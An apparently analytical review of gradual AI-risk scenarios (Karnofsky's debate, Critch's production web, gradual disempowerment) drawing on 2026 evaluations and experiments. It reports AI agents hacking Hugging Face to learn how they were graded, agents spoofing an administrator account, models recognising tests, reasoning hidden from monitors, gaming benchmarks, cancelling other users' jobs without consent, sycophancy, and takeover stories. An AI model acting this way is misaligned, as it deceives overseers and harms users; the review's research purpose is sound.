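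A is inconsistent about security, refusing to slow down because other countries might catch up, but also refusing the measures that would keep them from stealing the company's work. The last request, for a somewhat larger safety budget, needs nobody else's cooperation and wouldn't require the company to stop building anything. A turns it down with the same argument about staying ahead, although it would reduce the company's lead far less than a halt would. That argument is a good reason to refuse a halt, but A now habitually uses it to refuse every request.

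### Could one B have changed the outcome?

Karnofsky writes that versions of this conversation take place at many companies and many stages, and that people mostly keep going. If B wins once, the effect depends on which of B's requests is granted.

Suppose ten companies could each build the dangerous model, and B has a 90% chance of getting a halt at each one. If the ten debates are independent, the chance that every company halts is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At least one company will therefore probably build the model, even though B is likely to win any given debate. A company where B wins may also lose customers and staff to companies where A wins, leaving the industry run by people who agree with A.

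Research is different because other companies can copy the results. If B has only a 10% chance of winning more money for safety research at each company, the chance of winning at least once across ten companies is about 65%. One success might produce a method that all ten can use. The next B could then ask for a few easy changes to training instead of a halt, which is how Karnofsky thinks better research would change the conversation. The 65% figure assumes that the debates are independent, but in reality the same arguments and pressures recur everywhere, and a research budget doesn't guarantee a discovery. Still, winning this request early could change many of the later debates, which winning a halt at one company probably couldn't do.

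Security falls somewhere in between. A company that keeps its code from being stolen still has competitors, but it keeps any lead it has, and *AI 2027* shows how much easier it is for a company with a lead to pause.

All of this has to happen before the next stage, mass deployment, in which AI systems come to manage the finances of major companies, help politicians write laws, and run drone fleets. Many of these systems were built by other AI systems. The decision to automate military force, which looked distinct in Shulman's version, is just one item in a list here.

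The warnings then become much stronger. Digital neuroscience has improved, and researchers who examine a randomly chosen system often find hints that it is seeking as much power as it can get without being caught. AI systems rob a bank with help from the bank's own AI systems, which switch off the security. A new AI rights party takes over a small country, and many suspect that AI systems bribed or manipulated its members. Some companies build vast robot factories whose purpose nobody can explain.

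Christiano worries that no medium-sized warning will arrive. In Karnofsky's story, people get several, and many of them demand an immediate halt. Others call the incidents anomalies, or dispute neuroscience findings that the AIs think about what they can get away with by pointing out that people do this too. Karnofsky says it is too late by then, because the system behind an incident has already been greatly improved by the time people understand what happened. For example, if an investigation takes six months and a new model appears every three months, the findings describe a model two generations old.

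A better explanation than speed for why a halt would fail is that AI systems now both advise the politicians who would have to order it and run the companies that would have to obey. Speed alone isn't enough to explain the failure, since a halt would also give the investigators time to catch up. B knew too little to persuade A before mass deployment, and although far more people know enough afterwards, they have much less power to act.

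### How much reassurance was worth in 2026

Companies now have real versions of A's chart, and outside reviewers have examined some of them. In March 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. It was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence similar to A's. METR also found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, which would weaken the results.

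Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, partly from the company's experience with earlier models, that its newer models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. A's forecast for the bigger model rests on a similar inference. Unlike A, Anthropic lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

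Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the report's public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Even so, the main reason it gives for the low risk won't last, because Anthropic and its competitors are working to make their models more capable.

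One way to check what is behind a model's good behaviour is to read the reasoning it writes down as it works. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this may become less reliable as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

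Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that behaves well only in the situations it was trained on may have no hidden aims, but it would also produce a falling chart if the company kept measuring its behaviour in those situations. Cotra (2026) makes a related point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that outsiders can hardly tell from the alignment benchmarks companies publish whether training has improved the models or taught them to game the benchmarks.

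B's case would be stronger today in at least one respect. A dismisses digital neuroscience as speculative, but Lindsey and the rest of Anthropic's interpretability team now use such methods to investigate real incidents, including what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

### When people do respond to warnings

The events of 2026 also give some support to a more hopeful view. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that this and similar behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. The harm was fairly small, but the public reaction was fierce. According to Cotra, OpenAI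 and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of training, to improve safety, and a number of researchers and industry leaders now want to slow AI development as a whole. In Karnofsky's scenario, nobody in A's position says anything like that.

Kapoor and Narayanan would also put more effort into controlling what agents are able to do, and relatively less into giving them better aims. Limits on what an agent can do work whether it is honest or merely careful, so this approach avoids much of the problem with A's chart. They say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They expect control to need constant investment as agents improve. Christiano would add that it works only while the people designing the limits know something that the agents don't.

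The summer's events are less reassuring for two reasons. First, the public can respond only to incidents it hears about, and Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, reports that OpenAI seems to have known about one of them for many months before it became public. In that incident, agents turned an old German-language wiki into a message board for working on tasks together, and created an account that looked like an administrator's by replacing one letter of the name with a Cyrillic one. Second, Kapoor and Narayanan admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

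A's reasons are also still in use. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to the critic Nathan Calvin. Amodei argues that a responsible company has much more influence on the rest of the industry if it stays at the frontier. Unlike A, Amodei can list costly things the company did for safety, including delaying its Mythos model, so B has won some of the smaller requests at Anthropic. But B has lost ground on the largest. One of Calvin's complaints is that Anthropic's revised safety policy no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

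*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, 2026) is much less hopeful about how people respond. Kendiukhov argues that most takeover stories need a brilliant AI system because they assume a reasonably competent society. In his alternative, AI systems only slightly better than people work with human sympathisers on a deadly virus. The work is slow and partly documented on public blogs. Those who are alarmed have no power, and those in power are busy or have heard from interested parties that the concern is overblown. Companies also leave out safety techniques that would raise their costs by 2%. If companies do behave this way, A's refusal of B's last request is quite realistic.

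Kendiukhov's evidence is a list of embarrassing episodes at technology companies, most of them accidents. At OpenAI, for example, a bug reversed a reward signal and trained a model to be as sexually explicit as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only when the run had finished. Accidents like this are good evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence about whether people ignore warnings. A more direct example on the list followed a major security incident at OpenAI, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked there, wrote a memo calling its protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". By his account, the personnel department told him that his concerns were racist and unconstructive, and OpenAI later fired him. B makes much the same complaint about security and gets only a refusal.

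A careless society would probably have more medium-sized disasters than the careful one Christiano describes. One reader of Kendiukhov's essay suggests that some of these disasters might damage chip factories or research labs badly enough to halt AI development without anyone deciding to. Another hopes for a near miss that does severe damage and frightens organisations into being careful. That would help only if it came early enough, and in Karnofsky's scenario the bank robbery and the takeover of the small country come after AI systems are running much of the economy.

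## The production web: competition that continues whoever drops out

In Karnofsky's scenario, A's best reason for refusing to stop is that a less cautious company would go ahead. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, which Critch posted in March 2021, extends that reasoning to the whole economy. Companies automate because their competitors do, and eventually the automated companies can run without people by relying only on each other.

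### The story in order

The first version begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Tech companies use it to sell "management assistant" software, which analyzes a company's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them. The software spreads through nearly every industry, replacing managers and even some chief executives, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

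Highly automated companies negotiate faster, so they close more deals. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with each other, and with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. This network, the production web, can run without input from outside companies. One company in the web develops software that does engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their human workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

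Customers benefit from this because goods become very cheap. But human-run banks are too slow for the web, so its companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts are little help because competition policy is based on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are paying less.

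Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and people die out.

### What changes between versions

Critch then retells the story with different details.

| Version | Who automates first | Why oversight fails |
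|---|---|---|
| 1a | Managers | Companies leave the banks, and auditors have nothing to follow |
| 1b | Engineers, with managers later | As in 1a |
| 1c | Managers, then some banks | Countries with loose rules boom, and strict ones relent or fall behind |
| 1d | Programs that broker deals in a new digital currency | Free goods and favourable news slow any opposition |

Version 1c is the most useful for finding human choices because people in it do what a critic of 1a might recommend. Some banks automate and keep the web's business. Governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how the spending will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and the others must choose between following and falling behind. Some citizens ask for a shutdown, and governments find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who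 depend on them.

Version 1d is much faster. Within about five months, the deal-making programs have arrangements with almost every major company, and by the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day. Some officials worry, but governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic, because this looks like good news. In the second year, factories that build more factories start to cover the Earth.

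### Why it doesn't matter who takes which step

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whichever participants carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the people in front, who choose the route, can swap places with those behind without changing the destination. Critch adds that if you want to keep one friend away, it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going.

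Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, commented that roles in a market explain such outcomes better than particular firms do. An investigator would therefore check whether the market has monopolies, unions or effective regulation before asking what any one company did.

Wars can work the same way. In another of Critch's stories, two countries build systems to detect an attack, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, human officers monitor the systems' output, under public instructions to retaliate. A malfunction kills everyone in both versions. The officers have little choice, because the policy of deterring threats with threats has already determined what they will do.

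Critch thinks a robust process usually has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat corrects the temperature. For the walkers, the loop is the straggler's wish to rejoin the group. In the production web, the loop is competition. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to one that doesn't, so the economy returns to the same path.

This can happen even if the cautious companies never automate. Suppose 20 out of 100 equally large companies keep their human managers and grow by 3% a year, while the other 80 automate and grow by 10%. After 20 years, the cautious companies' share of the total has fallen from 20% to about 6%, although none of them has gone bankrupt.

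Real competition may be weaker than in this story. A later review of Critch's post praises its central idea but criticises the assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. Both would give people more time but wouldn't necessarily change the direction of events.

### Two explanations and two remedies

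One of Critch's two compatible explanations of the catastrophe focuses on the agents. None of them was primarily responsible, and the explanation suggests making sure each has a strong enough preference against pushing people aside.

The other concerns the process, in which competitive pressure to produce more gradually excluded people from control and then from existence. The natural remedy here is to reduce the pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways of dealing with one another.

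Critch thinks both remedies are valuable but wants more attention on the second, because correcting or shutting down one company leaves the others under pressure. Like the skippers in the fishing town, the companies need a rule that binds all of them.

It is harder to say what that rule would be. Critch says researchers still need to work out how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry, and what would convince the companies in it that a new arrangement was more cooperative. He doesn't want to abolish competition. He endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for a market in regulation, in which competition to find better ways of regulating AI would help the rules keep up with the technology.

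### Who could still have acted

The managers who buy the first software have authority over their own companies, but they have little reason to expect harm, and one manager's refusal would change almost nothing. Board members later know more and are worried, and they have the formal authority to order their companies to slow down. But the other companies in the web would carry on, so one board acting alone would have little effect.

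The regulators in version 1c have a better chance. They can already see that something needs explaining, and they act while the companies still depend partly on human customers and human law. But a country that regulates strictly on its own loses business to laxer ones. Governments of several large markets might succeed by agreeing on the same rules and refusing to let companies that moved elsewhere to avoid them trade there, but nobody in the story tries this.

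The last option is to shut the web down. Governments may still have the legal authority to order this, and nearly everyone eventually knows enough to want it, but by then a shutdown would mean civil war. The best time to act is therefore before people depend on the web for food and shelter, though that is also when it looks most like an ordinary economic boom.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, retells the story with more attention to this problem. In this version, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, goals they learned by imitating human business leaders. Some companies keep their human workers out of idealism and quickly fall behind. Partway through, the story reaches "an inflection point that is difficult for the characters in it to perceive". After that point, the web does more harm than good,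 but the change is so gradual that people struggle to organise against it.

This version also leaves people with a decision at the end, about when and how to physically stop the web. In the best case, they shut it down and then face decades of economic dislocation, hardship and possibly famine. In the worst case, they fight the companies or die out before they can organise a defence. Governments had the same option at the start, when stopping the web would have meant some lost profits rather than a possible famine.

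Critch and Russell want governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs. They give the example of lead in food, which slowly damages mental health in amounts too small for anyone to notice in a single meal, but which an agency can detect by testing. Similarly, auditing one company at a time might miss a production web, because the harm comes from how the companies interact. They therefore propose one or more institutions that would monitor the automated economy as a whole and assess whether people could still shut it down or redirect it.

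That assessment would give the characters the warning they lack, but it would help only if somebody could act on it. Critch and Russell note that rules adopted in only a few places may move harmful algorithms elsewhere without stopping them. This is what goes wrong in version 1c.

They also cite the flash crash of 2010, a real case of harmful interaction in which trading algorithms from many companies wiped over a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. People were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage because they still ran the market.

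### Would obedient companies build a production web?

In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano asked where the shareholders lose out. If every company's AI system pursued its owners' goals, he argued, each company would still automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as its rivals. But it would use the proceeds for its owners, and if oxygen were running short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as it had to build factories. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was going wrong. He concluded that the story is dangerous only to the extent that the individual systems are misaligned.

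Critch replied that the board has already told the system to stop asking. At first, the automated chief executive meets regularly with the board to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board cuts them back, perhaps even after the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they fail to negotiate a deal, and competition law may be an obstacle.

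Critch also objects to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. A score of 0.9999 looks almost perfect, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. This calculation shows a danger only if small errors accumulate and nobody corrects them.

Christiano sees a textbook case of misalignment in a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. He and Critch both think such a system would be dangerous, so this part of their disagreement is only about what to call it. Rohin Shah suggested that the story would stop being plausible if people fixed either the misalignment or the failure to coordinate, and Critch agreed.

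They also disagree about how much a company or country would lose by looking after people. Christiano thinks the loss is tiny. He estimates that someone who saves 95% of their income when the average is 99% would lose about half of their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his case. The cautious companies in the earlier example lost far more because they grew at less than a third of their rivals' rate.

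Critch accepts that supporting people takes few resources in the long run but worries about the early years. He imagines a group within one country that cares more about efficient business than about human values. The group makes the country richer in steps too small to alarm regulators, and a rival country then copies the group to keep up. Christiano asked why people who care about human welfare couldn't invest just as shrewdly. Critch answered that they would often gain influence most easily by investing in the ruthless companies or imitating them. Christiano still wanted a concrete example of how those companies would gain their first advantage, and he seems right that this step is missing.

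Carl Shulman doubted that governments would stand by. A few major powers control most of the relevant industry and military force, and if their AI advisers were honest, their leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century by giving up control of their technology, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single system.

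Honest AI systems would change much of the story, because the boards and regulators spend most of it unsure what is happening. But honesty might not remove the competitive pressure. In *What failure looks like*, the states that "put on the brakes" understand the danger and still fall behind. If looking after people costs as little as Christiano thinks, a board with an honest system has a real choice. If it costs much more, the board knows what is wrong but needs an agreement with its rivals before it can act without falling behind.

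### An experiment with separate agents

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a small part of this dispute, whether AI agents that each serve their own user produce worse results for the group. It compared teams of such agents with a single agent, the coordinator, that served everyone. The 77 scenarios covered four settings in which users compete for something limited. The researchers usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement and used up to five models in each setting. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message each other.

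| Setting | What counts as success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, as a share of the best feasible | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

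In the fourth setting, agents planned a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The reasons differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. The group usually scored higher in runs with this interference.

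Some of the remedies support Critch's interest in the rules of interaction. For the group bookings, Paliskara and colleagues added a check that stopped an agent from completing an order until it had read its messages. When they reran Opus 5's failed attempts, 73% succeeded with the check, compared with 46% without any change. When only a designated lead agent could complete the order, 47% succeeded. Improving the individual agents can work too. In the clinic, giving each agent better instructions was enough to raise the Opus 5 teams' success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

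The experiment doesn't test the control loop, because no agent went out of business for being careful. With the computing budget, the problem was closer to the opposite of a production race, since too few agents did anything. The agents also weren't perfectly aligned, so the failures weren't simply a clash of good intentions. In the group bookings, Opus 5 agents made at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of team runs, according to an AI judge whose ratings the researchers did not check against human judgments. Christiano could reasonably reply that better agents would have done better. Still, the results make it harder to assume that giving everyone a capable assistant will also serve the group.

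### People who don't mind

Critch has since developed a version in which obedient AI wouldn't be enough to prevent loss of control. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept an economy that no longer serves humans. These people gain power as that economy grows, until AI systems replace them too, though the systems may obey them throughout.

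This partly answers Christiano's question about the shareholders, because some of them don't think they are losing anything. It also makes the story less agent-agnostic, because the outcome now depends partly on people with an unusual view, whom others could outvote or refuse to work for.

Critch personally estimates about a 35% chance that humanity goes extinct after losing control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level ability, and a further 50% chance that it goes extinct through this slower process. He bases the claim about people's attitudes partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues.

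Critch now sees the most neglected opportunity in industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education. A hospital company needs living patients, so it has a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive. Critch wants such industries to gain enough from AI to keep their influence, and he has started a healthcare company.

In the comments under *My motivation and theory of change*, one reader asked how people could enforce such policies without economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that people must keep some of that power to avoid extinction. Another reader pointed out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the power today. That reader thought it would be harder to get them to agree that extinction is coming and on which policies would prevent it.

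## Gradual disempowerment: losing the means of correction

Critch thinks people must keep some real power in order to survive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people go on voting, owning shares and arguing about the news for a long time, but these activities affect less and less of what happens.

### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as the economy and the state, currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
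2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They control them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
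5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A company that grows rich without human workers can spend the money on lobbying for laws that make it richer.
6. If the systems all drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps to the extent that they can't feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Implicit control is easy to miss because nobody has ever lived in a society without it. Suppose a government wants to starve a rebellious province. It has to find soldiers to guard the grain, and some of them will have relatives there. It will also lose the province's taxes and harvests. The government's dependence on these people restrains it even if nobody in the province can vote, but automated guards, farms and factories would remove that dependence.

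### What the economy, the state and culture need people for

People matter to the economy as workers and as customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about two-thirds of GDP, and pay for work makes up more than half of national income. Workers' pay funds much of consumer spending, so companies have a strong reason to make what workers want to buy. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and most households have less to spend unless they get money some other way. Companies can still grow by selling to one another, as they do in Critch's production web.

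States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, discussed this dependence in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the *80,000 Hours* podcast. He argues that liberal democracy spread because schooling ordinary people and giving them a say in government made a country richer and stronger in war. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says, and he expects AI to end that protection.

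The closest existing case is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or minerals and depends much less on taxing its citizens' work. A reader commenting on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) explains that rulers who need skilled workers will pay for schools, roads and perhaps hospitals, while rulers with gold deposits near a port can do without them.

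Norway has earned a fortune from oil and remained a responsive democracy, which suggests that good institutions can last if they are strong before the money arrives. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs almost none of its people.

Another reader asked why the process hasn't already happened to people who don't work. Modern economies support many such people, who contribute little that a state or company needs. Someone answered that workers care about their relatives and friends, including those who can't work. This is probably part of the explanation, but it gives little comfort because the protection depends on people whom the state still needs.

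Culture depends on people to pass it on. A belief that requires its followers to stop eating won't last, because they will die. Groups whose ideas made them unproductive also tended to lose out to others. AI systems can write, read and pass on ideas themselves, so ideas that are bad for people could spread without harming the systems that spread them. Even critics of "Gradual Disempowerment" tend to find this argument persuasive.

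### Getting richer while losing influence

Disempowerment is relative when people control a shrinking share of the world's resources, even if they are living better than ever. It is absolute when they can no longer secure what they need to live.

The first can happen quickly without anyone getting poorer. Suppose 60 of an economy's income of 100 goes to people and 40 goes into expanding automated industry. If people's income grows by 2% a year and the amount going into industry grows by 20%, after 20 years people receive about 89 and automated industry about 1,530. People are almost 50% richer, but their share has fallen from 60% to about 5.5%.

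Whether they stay richer depends on prices. If the cost of the food, land and energy they need has doubled in the meantime, they are worse off than when they started. Duvenaud expects something like this, but only after a long, pleasant period in which goods and services become very cheap. He imagines living with his family on an acre of land or in a luxury apartment, having accepted opting out of the economy. Eventually some basic resource runs short. The government, or the rest of the economy, starts to treat it as "criminally decadent" to spend an acre of land and its sunlight on a few human brains when the same resources could run millions of more sympathetic digital minds.

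Duvenaud admits that he has no conclusive argument that people would lose even a small permanent income, and says keeping them alive might be very cheap. But he claims they would be very vulnerable.

Ordinary economic figures would not show this vulnerability. Ngo (2026), in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others act against you. He argues that the short-term gains from efficiency are easy to count, while the longer-term value of autonomy is hard to capture in economic terms. The family in the luxury apartment is rich by any normal measure but has almost no autonomy in this sense.

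### Why one system may not rescue another

If AI takes most jobs, the obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This might work well for years, but it would make citizens more dependent on the state just as the state was becoming less dependent on them. A worker who falls out with the government can usually still live on wages, while someone who depends on a state income would have no wages to fall back on.

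It could also set citizens against one another. Duvenaud points out that when people produce their own wealth, one person's success doesn't usually make a neighbour poorer. If everyone lives on shares of a fixed fund, they become like "a bunch of baby birds cheeping", because a larger share for one means less for the others. The government also has to decide whose way of life deserves support. Duvenaud accepts that people could avoid this rivalry by persuading the government to enlarge the fund.

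In *Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes how people tend to respond to the argument. If he says that humans will lose economic power, people answer that the state will redistribute wealth. If he says that the state will have less reason to listen to citizens, they answer that democratic values will hold it in check. If he raises doubts about culture, they suggest an economic or political fix. He compares this to a shell game, in which the pea is always under a different cup. Each answer is reasonable, but the economy, the state and culture are all losing their need for people at the same time, and each comes under more strain when it has to make up for another.

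Kulveit also suspects that people avoid the argument, partly because careers and funding in AI safety have developed around other risks. But he says he doesn't know what is really happening. A commenter offered the simpler explanation that most people hear a short summary and think it's wrong.

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, raises a stronger objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), discussed further below. He asks why the three systems wouldn't reinforce one another for the better, since they start out in reasonable shape. Wealthy citizens can fund honest media, honest media can expose bad officials, and good officials can protect citizens' wealth. Such feedback can stabilise a society as well as wreck it. To answer this objection, *Gradual Disempowerment* has to hold that losing the need for human work would shock all three systems enough to overwhelm these protections,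 a claim it argues for more than it demonstrates.

### Elections that change less and less

Voters in this story can win an election and still not get what they voted for. In Duvenaud's version, people fear for their jobs and every politician promises to protect them. The winners then find no workable way to slow automation, because any country that does so falls behind. Frustrated voters turn to another party, which faces the same pressure. Duvenaud expects any party that gets in to be too constrained to do what it promised. He isn't worried about one party seizing power for good.

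Politicians also come to rely on AI for advice, as they rely on human advisers now. This makes them better at their work, and for a while people feel better represented. So the politicians who hand over most of their thinking may be the most popular.

In gradual disempowerment, citizens keep the formal authority to change course and may know quite well what they want, but their choices slowly stop having an effect. Nobody cancels the elections or openly disobeys the government, yet a vote for human oversight might do a great deal in one election, a little in the next, and almost nothing ten years later. People in the other gradual stories mostly face a different problem. Karnofsky's B knows what to ask for but can't persuade A, and governments in the production web end up with a choice between civil war and doing nothing.

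Voters have had no say in important decisions before. Duvenaud notes that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

### Everyone, or only most people?

Davidson agrees that AI could leave most people with little power, but doubts that it would disempower everyone. If people can reliably make AI systems do what they want, he expects power to end up with a small group of owners and officials. In his rough notes, he guesses that all humans losing power even though people can control AI this way is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

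His economic argument is that people will keep their property even if their wages vanish. They own the companies and machines, so they receive the income, and AI systems can invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. If it didn't, governments could tax the wages at more than 50%.

Kulveit replied that property and taxes both depend on a state willing to enforce them, so this solution relies even more on the state. He added that people may have little say over money collected in their name. His example was the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors collected customs from about the 13th century. The king once had a lot of say over what they collected and could spend it himself.

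Davidson wasn't convinced, since property already depends completely on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf replied that a worker who loses their savings can go on earning, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This seems the best response, at least for ordinary people. It is weaker for a billionaire with properties in many countries, so Davidson may still be right that some people would keep their wealth.

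Davidson and Kulveit disagree similarly about culture. Davidson argues that people with money decide what sells, and that those who let AI exploit them will visibly do badly, so others will copy people who are flourishing. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want, so anyone who produces most of the culture also influences the demand for it. He points to anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no money but still influence how some of the richest people in the world think. Davidson answers that humans would own the AI systems producing the culture. This doesn't settle much, because an owner who wants profit may let a system publish whatever attracts attention.

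The disagreement about the state matters most for human choice. A few countries and companies lead AI development, and Davidson thinks perhaps a few dozen people control them. He can't see why these people would compete so fiercely that they all lost power, particularly if honest AI systems were warning them. At worst, he suggests, they could retreat to a bunker while the competition continued and later take charge of what their AI systems had won.

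Kulveit doubts that such people control their institutions in this way now. He thinks presidents and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they control them. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, he argues, the people in office will gradually end up approving whatever the systems produce. If the systems serve the president personally, the country is becoming a dictatorship, and both citizens and the rest of the state would fight that. Davidson asks why officials in the first case wouldn't notice what was happening and change the systems' goals.

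Ordinary citizens lose their influence whether Davidson or Kulveit is right. If Davidson is right, a few dozen people could still make a decision, and anyone trying to prevent the outcome knows whom to persuade. If Kulveit is right, those people would hold office without having power, so persuading them late in the process wouldn't achieve much.

Davidson also tried to write the most convincing version of the paper's story. It has about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. The AI systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully aligned either. To compete, people have to use systems that return less than 1% of what they produce and put the rest towards aims no human values. People increasingly choose AI that plays down the problem, and treat warnings as insults. Leaders can't agree to stop because neither side's AI can verify the other's without inspecting its code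 and training data, and neither side will allow that. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

### Would a good adviser warn people in time?

Many critics think honest and capable AI would solve the problem. People would ask their AI systems where things were heading, the systems would tell them, and people would act differently as a result. This argument is stronger than the claim that experts will warn people, because everyone could have an adviser who understood the situation and worked only for them.

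Kulveit questions the last part. The most capable systems will probably come from a large company or a government, and he doubts that they will represent individual users faithfully. One defender of the paper imagines asking such a system for help. In the imagined reply, the system agrees that people are losing control and says that avoiding this would take a massive reform of government. It then says it can't advise on destabilising the government and offers mental health advice instead.

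People may also not want the warning. AI researcher Steve Byrnes has proposed a "law of conservation of wisdom", the idea that AI built to satisfy unwise people won't make them wise. According to a comment in the discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, a person may prefer not to disturb the status quo or question a cherished belief. A system that respects this preference does what the person wants, even if they later regret it. Developers could build systems that push people to think harder, but those systems would be steering their users, making it unclear who is in control.

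In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could weaken a person's judgment or control over their life. In some conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it passed firm moral judgment on people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote entire personal messages that users seemed to send word for word.

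Severe cases occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships and lifestyle. Disempowerment potential became more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to interactions with more of it.

Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas worked on both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the study is much narrower. It covers the effect of a conversation on one person, not whether states and companies still need people. It also measures potential for harm rather than actual harm, and users of one company's assistant may not resemble everyone else. A rate below 1 in 1,000 could still involve many people. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 2,000 would mean 50,000 severe cases daily.

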